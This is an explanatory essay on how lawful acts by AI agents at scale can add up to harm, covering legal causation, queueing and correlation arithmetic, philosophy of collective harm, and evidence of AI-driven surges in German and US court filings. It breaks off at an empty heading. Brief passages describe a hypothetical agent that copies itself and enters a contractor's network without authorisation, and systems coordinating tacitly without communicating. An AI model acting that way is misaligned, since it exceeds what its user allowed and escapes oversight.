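# Individually lawful acts that add up to catastrophe when AI performs them at scale

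## Why law that judges one act at a time can miss a combined harm

Aggregate harm is harm that many acts produce together, though none of them would cause it alone. Courts and regulators handle it awkwardly because they mostly judge one act by one actor. AI systems that act on people's behalf could make this kind of harm much more common.

Suppose a welfare office turns down someone's claim for a benefit, and the claimant asks an AI system to help with a complaint. The system drafts forty pages, cites the right regulations, attaches the medical records and files everything through the office's website. The claimant has a right to complain, the website sets no page limit, and everything in the complaint is true. A clerk who would once have spent half an hour on a one-page letter now spends a morning on the complaint. If a million people do the same in one year, the office misses its deadlines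 and people with urgent claims wait behind everyone else, even though nobody has broken a rule.

### The parts of legal responsibility

To hold someone responsible for a harm, a court normally needs an identifiable actor, an act, some fault, a causal link and the harm itself. Most of tort and criminal law follows this pattern, though strict liability doesn't require fault and the crime of attempt doesn't require harm. Each of these elements is easier to apply to a single act than to a million acts.

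The law has traditionally treated the actor as a person. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Law-Following AI* that even rules for corporations and governments work by regulating the humans through whom those bodies act. In the benefit case, the complaints came from a million identifiable people, and no one person filed them all. A lawyer can check one complaint against the rules on complaints and find that it complies, but the surge as a whole isn't anybody's act, so there is no single act to check.

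The case against an individual claimant fails mainly on fault. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, points out that the standard of care in negligence refers to a "reasonable person" and that most crimes require a guilty mind. Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, notes that courts seldom hold people responsible for things they had no way of anticipating or preventing. The claimant probably didn't anticipate the other 999,999 claimants. Even if the claimant knew about the surge from the news, a reasonable person with a good claim and a deadline would still file, because holding back would mean losing the benefit to save the office one morning of work.

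Suppose the office can handle 200,000 of these complaints a year before it starts missing deadlines, and a million arrive. Under the usual test of causation, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The office would still miss deadlines if any one complaint were removed, so by this test no complaint caused the failure. Lawyers have a better test for such cases, called NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set), and *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) builds its own rule of attribution on it. Under NESS, an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that would have been sufficient for the outcome. Any 200,001 complaints would have been enough to make the office miss deadlines, and every complaint in a set of exactly that size is necessary, so every claimant counts as a cause. That seems more sensible than concluding that nobody does,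 but it leaves a court with a million defendants, each without fault and with about a millionth of the responsibility.

One complaint by itself only takes up some staff time, and the office employs staff to handle complaints. The serious harm is months of delay, and it falls on strangers who have no dealings with the claimant.

This problem is different from that of harms that are hard to trace. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that legal frameworks are poorly equipped for AI because they presume traceable causal chains and identifiable human agency. In the benefit case both presumptions hold, because the office has a name and a timestamp for every complaint. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two problems in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. When investigators can't establish which AI agent caused a failure,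 the record may be incomplete or the decisive step may be buried in it, and better record-keeping helps with either. But sometimes the harm emerged from many individually reasonable actions, so there is no decisive step for better records to reveal. Reid and colleagues call this "diffuse causation" and conclude that the harm can be attributed only to the participating agents as a group.

Lawmakers can regulate totals as well as single acts. Banking rules cover people who split up payments to stay under a reporting threshold, and fisheries regulators limit the total catch. But somebody had to notice that those totals mattered and write rules for them, and where nobody has, the law judges each act separately by default.

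### What kept the totals down

Friction, meaning the time, money, skill or trouble an act takes, partly explains why such a large gap in the default didn't let more harm through before. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses a division from research on public administration to describe three kinds of friction people face when dealing with a government office: learning costs (finding out that a benefit exists and whether they qualify), compliance costs (forms, documents, deadlines) and psychological costs (explaining the same thing to one official after another). Demand tends to rise when any of these falls. When Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, reports went up by 33%.

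Procedures were rarely made difficult to prevent overload, though some governments do keep theirs burdensome to hold down take-up. In the harder-hit services that Schmitz and colleagues examined, there were few structural limits on how much anyone could submit, and the difficulty of submitting had kept volume down instead. Their best example predates AI. "Vexatious litigants" file large numbers of meritless claims, each of which they are entitled to file, and collectively overwhelm a court. Courts have coped by dealing with one litigant at a time, because the cost of filing kept such people rare. Publishing had a similar unplanned limit. In 2023 the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld closed to new submissions because so many of them came from AI. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) attributes the closure to a system that had relied on the difficulty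 of writing to limit volume.

Left to themselves, a million people with the same grievance also won't all act on it in the same month or in the same way. Some never hear that they can complain, some telephone, and some mean to complain but forget. An office can plan for that variation. A practice that spreads from person to person also usually spreads slowly enough for lawmakers to see it coming and change the rules.

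AI systems have clearly reduced friction already. A long, legally informed document now takes its sender a few minutes, and systems that can also fill in forms, track deadlines and handle replies will reduce the remaining work. They could plausibly reduce variety too, but this is less certain. Kolt expects agents that draft and interpret law to be built on a handful of base models, so agents that look different will behave in highly correlated ways. He is writing about legal doctrine, but the reasoning would apply equally to agents that file complaints or trade shares. It depends on the market for base models staying concentrated and on users' instructions not making the agents behave very differently.

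The worry about having too little time to react is the weakest of the three, at least for services like the benefit office. Officials there can see the queue, and Schmitz and colleagues find that fees, rate limits and similar measures are quick to introduce and probably sufficient in most cases. But these measures keep out poorer and less confident applicants first. A harm that builds up across many institutions at once is more worrying, because no official can see all of it.

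### Agents, principals and three arrangements

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with some autonomy and can use tools such as a browser or a payment account. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the term for systems that plan, adapt over several steps and act with little or no human oversight, while Schmitz and colleagues include ordinary consumer chatbots, since these can typically search the web. The wider definition suits this subject better, because the benefit case requires only a chatbot and a claimant willing to send what it writes.

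An instance is one running copy of a model, and a single model can run as millions of instances at once. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), drawing on American and Australian government standards, defines the developer as the party that creates the model and the deployer as the party that puts it into a product or service, whether for its own staff or for the public. Some legal writers also count developers, deployers and users as principals. Keeping the terms separate makes it easier to ask which party could have done something about the combined harm.

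That depends heavily on how principals and models line up, and three arrangements cover most of the ground:

- One principal runs many instances. A debt collector, say, has ten thousand instances filing small claims in its own name. Here there is an actor who did the whole thing, knows how big it is and could have made it smaller, so a court can treat the debt collector much as it treats a vexatious litigant.
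- Many principals use the same model. A million claimants each ask the same company's assistant for help. No claimant controls the sum, but one developer shaped the behaviour of every instance and may be able to change it for all of them.
- Many principals use different models. The claimants are spread over a dozen assistants from competing firms. No private party stands over the whole, which leaves public authorities, or some agreement among the firms.

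Reid and colleagues sort deployments similarly, but by governance instead of by model. Their three categories are agents governed by one organisation, agents from several organisations that share an agreed set of rules, and agents that meet on open infrastructure with no central authority. The match isn't exact, because a million strangers using the same assistant have a developer in common but haven't agreed on any rules with each other. Their main finding still applies, which is that each step from the first category to the third puts the available controls further beyond the reach of any single organisation.

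Real cases may well be messier than any of these. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a case that combines one principal, many instances and several models. In 2030, a user lets an agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent spawns seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult a rival company's model, while a cluster of cheap open-source agents probes the neighbouring networks. Three months later the FBI comes to the user's home because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without authorisation.

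### What "lawful" means

The last story involves unauthorised access, which is a crime the first time it happens, so it is not an example of lawful acts adding up to harm. The difficulty there is working out who committed the crime. Arbel and colleagues want every AI action tied to a human principal, which would help a great deal in their case but hardly at all with the benefit office, where everyone already knows who the principals are.

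Here, "lawful" means that no act in the series breaks any civil, criminal or administrative rule, including the rules on fraud and impersonation. If even a tenth of the million complaints contained invented medical evidence, the office would have an ordinary enforcement problem, possibly a very large one, and could use fraud law to address it. Whether an act is lawful also depends on the law at the time. Once a legislature limits each claimant to one complaint a year, a second complaint in the same year is unlawful, and an agent that follows the law will not file it.

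The best-known flood of public comments in the United States was not made up only of individually lawful acts. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal "net neutrality" rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the New York Attorney General found that 18 million of them were fake, including millions paid for by a broadband industry campaign. The Daily Beast reported that a nineteen-year-old college student had submitted about 7.7 million comments using automated software and fabricated identities.

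Legally, the episode is close to the opposite of the problem here, because a comment under a made-up name is objectionable by itself, and an investigator who finds one needn't count the others. People sometimes cite the episode as a preview of what AI will do to public consultation, and it is a fair picture of the volume. It would be a case of lawful aggregate harm if the student were replaced by 7.7 million real people, each of whom asked an agent to write down an opinion they actually held. American agencies must take public comments into account when they make rules, as Axios notes, so the regulator would have to consider the same volume of comments, with no offence to investigate.

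### The objection to law-following AI

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues define law-following AI in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) as AI agents designed to refuse illegal orders and illegal means, together with the policy of requiring such agents in certain settings. The aggregation objection is that an agent could meet this standard in every act and still help to cause a catastrophe, because the law it follows doesn't judge the combined effect of those acts. If the objection works, it probably works just as well against other per-action targets (standards that apply to each act separately), such as harmlessness or obedience to the user. For example, the agent that drafted the forty-page complaint met both of those standards.

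Kolt argues that existing laws were not written for computer systems that operate at superhuman speed and scale, so agents that comply with them may still produce bad outcomes for society. Agents, potentially billions of them, may make rapid, small decisions that are "individually benign but collectively destructive". He says this could happen in personal, commercial or government settings, but he doesn't work through an example or estimate how likely it is.

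He also gives the obvious reply that human law has dealt for centuries with systemic harm from corporations and governments, which are more capable than any individual. He calls its record "mixed". The comparison seems to help most where one principal runs many instances, because a corporation, however large, is a single party that a court can name and fine, whereas the million claimants have no central organization.

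The harms observed so far are far from catastrophic. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 suspected cases of AI-driven surges in demand on public services, and they describe the effects to date as moderate: overworked staff, calls for bigger budgets, and calls to relax the duty to reply. They don't think the surges pose a severe operational risk to governments. Predicting a catastrophe from these cases requires assuming that the same mechanism will reach something a society can't do without, and that the damage will grow faster than anyone with the authority to stop it can act.

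## How harmless acts add up to a serious harm

Small acts can combine into a large harm in at least four ways, and all four could happen at the benefit office. Each long complaint takes up a clerk's time, and the hours add up (addition). Past a certain volume, the office starts to miss its deadlines (a threshold). Well before that, the wait grows much faster than the number of complaints (congestion). If the complaints tend to arrive together, the office can't staff for them (correlation). The harm that one more complaint does is different in each case.

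### Addition and thresholds

Under simple addition, every act does the same small harm, and the total is the number of acts times the harm of each. People call such an act harmless because its harm is too small for anyone to bother about. If a forty-page complaint takes a clerk three and a half hours longer than a one-page letter, a million of them take an extra 3.5 million hours, or a year's full-time work for about 2,200 clerks. Officials who know how much extra time one complaint takes can find the total by counting the complaints.

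With a threshold, by contrast, total harm is zero up to a certain number of acts, then jumps to a large amount. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, gives the example of a village that lives off the fish in a small lake. If every fisher keeps to a fixed catch, the stock replaces itself indefinitely, but if several dozen people each take one extra fish, the population crashes. Suppose the stock can lose 40 extra fish and still recover. Anyone who judged overfishing by the effects of the first 40 would conclude that it was harmless, though taking one more would cause the crash.

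### Congestion

Queues lie between the two. In the basic model of a queue, where cases arrive at random and one office works through them, the mean time a case spends in the system is 1/(capacity − arrivals). If an office can handle 100 cases a month and receives 90, each case takes an average of a tenth of a month, or about three days. If filings rise 10%, to 99, the average is a whole month, ten times as long. At 100 or more the formula no longer applies, because the queue keeps growing while filings continue at that rate.

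How much the wait grows depends mostly on the office's spare capacity. If the same office received 50 cases a month and filings rose by 10% to 55, the wait would lengthen by only 11%. The formula gives long-run averages, so a surge that lasted a few weeks would lengthen the wait by less.

Multiplying the wait by the number of arrivals gives the average number of open cases. With 89 filings a month the office has about 8 open cases, and with 90 it has 9. With 98 it has 49, and with 99 it has 99. One more filing a month therefore adds about 50 months of combined waiting in the busier office. The person who filed it waits one of those months, and other people wait the remaining 49 between them. In the quieter office, the same filing adds less than one month to other people's combined wait. The filer cannot tell these situations apart by looking at the complaint.

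### Correlation

Correlation between agents' decisions affects how much the number of acts varies from one period to the next. Suppose a million people each have an AI agent that has a 10% chance of filing something with an office each month. The office should expect 100,000 filings a month. If the agents decide independently, most of the variation cancels out, and the total typically differs from 100,000 by only about 300.

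The variance of a sum of n equally variable choices is n × variance × (1 + (n − 1) × correlation). The variance of one agent's choice here is 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9). If a million agents choose independently, the total has a variance of 90,000 and a typical swing of 300, the square root of the variance. If the correlation between any two agents is 0.01, the expression in brackets comes to about 10,000, so the typical swing is 100 times as large, about 30,000. An office that can take 110,000 filings a month would practically never exceed its limit in the independent case, but would exceed it in roughly one month out of three in the correlated case, although the average number of filings is the same.

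When people choose independently, the total swings less relative to its average as the population grows, which is partly why insurers can plan. But with a correlation of 0.01 between their choices, the swing stays at about 30% of the average however large the population becomes.

Instances of one model run on the same weights (the numbers set by training), so two instances that receive the same facts will tend to choose alike. Most systems add some randomness to each answer, which averages out across a million instances, but a shared tendency doesn't. If the model slightly overestimates the odds that a complaint will succeed, it does so for every user, and when the developer releases an update, the tendencies of every instance may change at about the same time. Even small shared changes can produce a correlation of 0.01. In the example, the chance of filing would only have to drift up and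 down by about three percentage points for all agents together, say from 10% in one month to 13% in another.

The essay *The Pando Problem* extends the idea beyond a single model. Developers train most leading models in similar ways and on overlapping data, and the same adversarial attacks work on many of them. The essay also describes how systems could coordinate without communicating, if each predicts what similar systems will do and treats that prediction as a reason to do the same. It contains no measurements, though, and stresses that the behaviour of these systems depends heavily on context. Because users supply different contexts, the systems' behaviour could be highly correlated for some choices and almost uncorrelated for others.

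People's actions are also correlated, because people read the same news and face the same deadlines. The factor of 100 therefore overstates what would change if agents replaced them. If people already had a correlation of 0.0025, agents with a correlation of 0.01 would only double the swing.

### Whether a contributor does wrong

Neither this arithmetic nor the courts' tests of causation settle whether a person who contributes to such a harm does anything wrong. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly using cases in which one person's act makes no noticeable difference.

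In Jonathan Glover's 1975 example, a hundred villagers sit down to lunches of 100 beans each, and a hundred armed bandits arrive. If each bandit took one villager's lunch, each would plainly have harmed someone. Instead, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but none of them would notice the loss of one bean. According to *Ethical Theory* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, Glover's answer is to count each contribution as a fraction of the noticeable harm rather than as zero. Each bandit's share is therefore 100 beans, or one lunch, regardless of how many plates they came from.

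That seems right for the bandits, partly because each removes 100 beans. But dividing a total into shares leads to bad choices in other cases. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a hundred trapped miners whom four people can save by standing on a platform. Four people are already available without me, and I could go elsewhere and save ten other lives alone. If I join them anyway, there are five of us and my share of the rescue is twenty lives, which is more than ten. But then ten people die needlessly. Parfit concludes that we should judge an act by the difference it makes, which a share of the total doesn't measure.

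Some contributors to terrible harms seem to make no difference. In Parfit's best-known case, as the New Statesman retells it, a thousand torturers, known to philosophers as the Harmless Torturers, each press a button that turns the switch once on each of a thousand instruments, each attached to a victim. All the victims end up in severe pain, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

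Parfit responded in 1984 that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong if it is "one of a set of acts that together harm other people". He supported this with a simpler case, in which two people shoot someone at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed the victim. Neither gunman changes the outcome, given what the other does, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly.

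The principle needs a rule for who belongs to the set. The victim would also have survived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but that doesn't make Astaire a killer. Parfit's rule was to pick the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, objects that a torturer can still ask why a turn of the dial that makes no difference belongs to the set that does the harm. Nefsky adds that Parfit conceded in 1986 that the rules for membership didn't work, because they excluded the acts they were supposed to include.

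Two years later, Parfit abandoned the appeal to sets of acts. In *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), a rough draft he never published, he admitted that "the mistake was mine". He now thought that individuals make decisions and deserve blame, and that groups don't do either separately from their members. On this view, what each person ought to do depends on the expected results of that person's own act, given the evidence available.

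### Kagan's expected-value reply

*Reasons and Persons* gave an earlier example of this reasoning. Suppose a vote in an American presidential election has a one in a hundred million chance of deciding the result, and electing the better candidate would benefit two hundred million Americans. The expected benefit of the vote is then twice the average benefit per American, which could easily be worth a trip to the polling station.

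Kagan applies the same reasoning to collective harm in general, and his main example is buying a factory-farmed chicken. The butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25, so a customer has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. In expectation, each purchase therefore causes one more chicken to suffer, and Kagan assumes that a chicken suffers more than a diner gains from eating it.

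Kagan discusses at length how a purchase can trigger an order without changing how many crates the butcher orders. If 67 people buy chickens in a day, the butcher orders two crates, and would still have ordered two if any one of the customers had stayed at home. Even the fiftieth customer, whose purchase triggered the second order, made no difference, because the next customer would have triggered it instead. So a purchase matters only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, in which case every customer's purchase matters. Someone with no idea of the total should still put the chance that their purchase matters at 1 in 25.

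More generally, suppose n people act, together causing harm B and gaining benefits g, where B is greater than g. Each act then has an expected value of (g − B)/n, which is negative. This reasoning applies only to people who don't know how many others will act. Kagan accepts that if a customer somehow knew that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day, a consequentialist (someone who judges acts only by their results) would have no objection to the purchase, leaving aside its influence on others.

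The Harmless Torturers case looks harder, because there seems to be no chance that one turn of the dial makes the pain worse. Kagan argues that a case like this can't exist. Imagine one victim and a thousand switches. The victim answers "no" when asked about pain with no switches on, and "yes" with all thousand on. If every step felt the same as the one before, the answer could never change. So at least one step must change how the victim feels, even if the change is as slight as reporting mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. Kagan concludes that every collective harm of this kind has triggers, and that expected-value reasoning can be applied to all of them.

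### Nefsky on imperceptible differences

Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan the same year, arguing in part that there may be no sharp threshold to cross. A fish population could go from healthy to doomed without the removal of any particular fish making the difference, much as no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap.

Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, partly agrees with each of them. The leading theories of vagueness imply that every case of collective harm has a threshold, which supports Kagan, but not that anyone could perceive crossing it. If only perceptible differences in pain matter morally, a torturer could cross the threshold without doing any harm that counts. Kagan could avoid this by assuming that if state 1 feels the same as state 2, and state 2 the same as state 3, then state 1 must feel the same as state 3, but Gunnemyr considers that assumption controversial.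 Kagan also suggests that a victim who can't tell two neighbouring states apart might still notice that only one of them feels different from a third. Gunnemyr doubts that this is always possible.

Nefsky also worries about cases where each person risks making at most a very tiny difference, which the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) discusses. With one victim and a thousand torturers, even the torturer who crosses a threshold makes the pain only slightly worse, and a modest reward might outweigh that. A defender of Kagan can reply that each torturer's expected harm is still a thousandth of the whole agony. If every torturer's reward outweighs that thousandth, the thousand rewards together outweigh the agony, and a consequentialist has to approve of the torture as a whole. Many people will find this repugnant, but the fault would lie in weighing rewards against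 agony at all, and Kagan's estimate of the effect of one act could still be correct.

### Budolfson on buffers

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, accepts that thresholds exist but disputes the probability of crossing one. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gives the rest to a neighbour to burn. If he sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next. Kagan's reasoning implies that a customer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts to be printed, so buying one shirt adds one shirt in expectation. But someone who knows Richard's sales figures knows that he has almost no chance of selling exactly 18,001, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero.

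Budolfson thinks real supply chains resemble Richard's basement. Wholesalers send unsold meat to dog food plants, and ranchers feed their cattle less in bad years. Even small buffers like these can keep one shopper's choice from affecting production, as long as they are reliable. On this view, the mistake is to assume that someone who doesn't know the exact total doesn't know anything else either.

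Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them. Each customer is then less likely to reach a threshold, but reaching one triggers a larger order. Richard's customer has an expected effect near zero because she has unusually good information about both the threshold and the sales. A shopper who knows only that buffers exist somewhere in the chicken trade knows very little about where the thresholds are. Hedden adds that the expected effect needn't be a whole chicken to make the purchase wrong. If one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred, an expected increase of about 0.01 chickens would be enough.

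Hedden defends only some of Kagan's claims. Expected value fails in some cases with infinitely many people, and some collective harms may have no trigger, because two neighbouring outcomes can be not exactly equal even though neither is better. Hedden argues that a suitable theory of choice can still condemn contributing in most cases people care about.

### Where the dispute stands

Budolfson seems right that no argument can show, without empirical evidence, that an act's expected effect equals the average effect. Hedden accepts this, so their remaining disagreement is largely about what people know and how particular markets work. Kagan's estimate is reasonable for someone who knows only the rough total and that a threshold exists. As people learn more, the expected effect usually falls towards zero, but it rises enormously for the few who learn that they are right at the threshold.

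Even a sound estimate of expected harm may lead us to condemn too much. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, compares Ms. Lavish, who heats an indoor pool and drives an SUV along a scenic road most Sundays for fun, with Ms. Green, who lives in a tiny flat and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. One of Green's trips can produce as much carbon dioxide as one of Lavish's and give her about as much pleasure. If the expected harm is large enough to make Lavish's drive wrong, Green's is wrong too, and if it is too small, neither is wrong. Nefsky thinks a good theory should imply that Lavish's way of life is wrong without ruling out Green's hike, and a method that weighs one trip at a time can't do that. A strict consequentialist could accept that both drives are wrong, but few people would find that easy to believe.

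Nefsky argues that an act can help bring about a result without making the difference between one result and another. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) uses another of Parfit's cases, in which ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. One pint gives each man one extra drop. Some philosophers say that a person should add a pint to take part in the rescue. Nefsky answers that pouring in water is hardly taking part if the water is useless, and that if the point is to express concern, holding up a banner would do just as well. So the pint has to be of some use to the men, even if none of them would feel worse without it.

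It isn't obvious what that use could be. *What is the point of helping?* (2019) argues that even if people sometimes have a reason to act when they seem unable to make a difference, it can't be the reason Nefsky identifies. Most of these philosophers agree that the torturers do wrong and that the water is worth pouring, but they haven't agreed on an explanation that covers both cases with a hidden threshold and cases where nobody could ever feel the difference.

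## Courts and public services flooded by lawful requests

Germany's social courts closely resemble the hypothetical benefit office with its million complaints. They hear disputes over unemployment benefits, pensions, health insurance and disability support. Claimants pay no court fees, many have no lawyer, and the judges must examine every case they receive.

If a German jobcentre, the office that pays basic income support, turns down someone's claim, that person can ask a court to order a provisional payment. Without help, they would have to find out that this is possible, set out the facts and the law in German, and answer the court's questions. A chatbot can explain the procedure in their own language, draft the application in a few minutes and write a reply to every letter from the court. More people therefore apply, and their applications get longer. The courts can't grow as quickly.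 Hesse had 82 judges' posts at its seven social courts in 2025, the same as the year before, according to Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026). A court can't close to new cases as the magazine Clarkesworld closed to new stories, so either the judges spend less time on each case or more cases wait.

Schmitz and colleagues call this agentic flooding: a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a public service, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains the service. Number and complexity need different remedies. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages, and a rule allowing each claimant one letter a year would not have shortened them.

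### A search in twelve countries

To find cases of flooding, Schmitz and colleagues looked at 13 areas of government, such as health, tax and housing, in each of 12 countries. They used a language model to list 2,288 services that AI might be flooding, then used further models to search the web for evidence on nearly all of them. A service entered the dataset only if AI could plausibly have made it easier to use, if demand had visibly changed, and if officials or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. A human reviewer checked every case before it went in, and 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three conditions.

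Officials pointed to AI in 58 of the 84 cases (69%), and only outside sources did so in the rest. Courts and legal services account for 19 cases, complaints to regulators for 10 and benefits for 9. In 87% of cases, people used AI to generate text, usually doing everything else by hand. There was no evidence yet of agents that work through government websites on their own. Requests became more complex in 90% of cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in half.

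The 87% may reflect what officials can recognise as much as what people do. A judge notices a chatbot's prose, but a form filled in by an agent looks like any other. Officials may also blame AI for surges that have other causes. Only 25 of the cases include yearly volume figures, and demand for some services began rising before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Schmitz and colleagues think flooding is probably widespread, but they warn that their data can't establish how common it is or how much of it AI caused.

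Most of the 84 cases involve ordinary users acting in good faith, but some are unlawful. In Brazil, for example, people committed fraud by applying for disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates.

### Germany's social courts

Schmitz and colleagues mention a 55% rise in the caseload of some German social courts in 2025, but that figure covers only urgent applications in North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, according to *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), a statement by the German judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung. Urgent applications had fallen from 8,569 in 2016 to 4,888 in 2024, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Anträge auf einstweiligen Rechtsschutz vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026), so a 55% rise brings them to about 7,600. Ordinary suits, which are far more numerous, rose by only 9.3%, to 66,308, according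 to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). Together, applications and suits grew by about 13%, and their total was still well below that of 2018, when ordinary suits alone numbered 89,384.

Other official figures are similar. At Duisburg's social court, urgent applications rose from 705 to 1,080 in 2025 and ordinary suits rose by 10%, according to the court's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026). Hesse's social courts received 19% more cases in 2025 than in 2024, though fewer than in any year from 2016 to 2020. Their filings in the first quarter of 2026 were 46% higher than in the same quarter of 2025. The newest national figures, from welfare groups and a lawyers' association, are reported in Sell's *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (2026). They show that urgent court applications against jobcentres rose by 125% year on year from January to July 2026, and suits by 19%.

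The Duisburg court thinks AI is largely responsible for its jump in urgent applications. The jump began in the second half of 2025, and many of the applicants had no lawyer. But Hesse's higher social court also points to the rising cost of living, and the welfare groups accuse jobcentres of making harsher decisions. AI probably explains a good part of the rise in urgent applications, but less of the rise in ordinary suits.

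So far the courts have mostly kept up. *Geschäftsentwicklung des Sozialgerichts Detmold im Jahr 2025* reports that the court's open cases fell slightly even though new cases rose by 11%. The average suit in Duisburg took 13.65 months in 2025, down from 14.8. In Hesse, the average fell from 1.5 to 1.2 months for urgent cases but rose from 20 to 20.7 months for ordinary suits. These averages cover only finished cases, so a growing backlog takes a while to affect them. Duisburg finished 8% fewer cases than in 2024 and ended the year with 4.4% more open cases.

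### Self-represented cases in US federal courts

The best data come from the United States. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) analysed more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since the 2005 fiscal year, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For almost two decades, people without a lawyer brought or defended about 11% of these cases. In the 2025 fiscal year the share reached 16.8%. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year up to 2022 to 41,490 in 2025. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides didn't fall, so the rise isn't simply due to people dropping their lawyers.

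Nearly all the growth in self-represented cases came from plaintiffs. It was concentrated in types of case where people already often represented themselves, such as civil rights and foreclosure, while the self-represented share barely changed in fields such as patents and product liability. We would expect this pattern if AI mainly made complaints easier to write. The rise was also too widespread to have a local cause. In all but six states, there were more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year before AI.

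Shah and Levy also counted docket entries, the court's record of each filing, order and hearing, in the 54 of 94 districts with full data. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than the average before AI. The number of these cases had risen by about 87%, and the entries per case had risen by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. Most federal cases have lawyers on both sides, so the 158% doesn't measure the courts' whole workload. In those cases, entries per case rose by 23%.

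To check for AI use directly, Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year since 2019. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. Because the sample includes complaints by lawyers, and probably too few by people without a lawyer, it can't be used to estimate how many self-represented plaintiffs use AI.

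Everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. Shah and Levy therefore claim only that the pattern is hard to explain without AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers two other explanations. One is that more households are in debt, and people who fall behind get sued and can't afford a lawyer. But that would add self-represented defendants, and the number of cases in which only the defendant was self-represented fell from 4,650 a year to 3,896. The other is that federal agencies have cut back enforcement since early 2025, leaving people to sue for themselves. The cutback fits the growth in plaintiffs better and may explain part of the jump in 2025, the largest so far, but the rise began in 2023.

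Georgetown Law also objects that the detector's benchmark didn't include legal texts. That is a fair reason to distrust the exact percentages, but it doesn't explain why the detector flagged almost nothing before 2023 and has flagged more every year since, unless people's own writing has changed.

*The New Pro Se*, a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs rose from 11.33% to 16.94%, and that the increase remained after adjusting for earlier trends. Both studies cover the same courts, so this one is stronger evidence of the size of the rise than of its cause.

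### Demand that friction had held back

Much of this demand probably existed before AI. Colbert (2026) argues in *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* that AI is filling a gap left by too little investment in civil legal representation, though it doesn't replace a lawyer. The German courts also report that specialist lawyers are scarce, that the flat fees for benefit cases attract few of them, and that some claimants use AI to get past a language barrier.

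Many of the German claims also have merit. According to Sell, between a quarter and a third of the objections to jobcentre decisions that closed in 2025 led to at least a partial correction, as did a third of the suits. About half of the successful objections succeeded because the authorities had made a mistake or omission.

American filings don't seem to have become weaker either. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% after, while the share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%. With so many more cases, the number of settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900. Outright wins stayed below 1%. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy says it is unclear whether people are getting more substantive access to justice.

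AI can make a filing easier to handle. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) quotes Judge Braswell, an American judge who gets through AI-drafted motions faster than those litigants write themselves, because the arguments are clearer, despite the invented citations. German judges, by contrast, report that they have to search very long texts for the main point, and that they find made-up rulings and false factual claims. The Neue Richter*innenvereinigung adds that chatbots harm some claimants, for example by recommending an urgent court application to people who haven't yet applied to the jobcentre.

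Requests that are each reasonable can together flood a court, as happened in Vermont. Self-represented cases in the federal court there rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in the 2024 fiscal year. Nearly all the new cases came from immigrants who wanted a judge to order the immigration agency to decide their overdue applications. Online guides explained how to draft such a suit with AI and recommended filing in Vermont, where the court is small and works quickly.

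If most of the new requests are justified, services that can't cope with them were relying on people not to claim what they were owed. That is a strong reason not to blame the claimants, but the services would still have a backlog.

### The most exposed services

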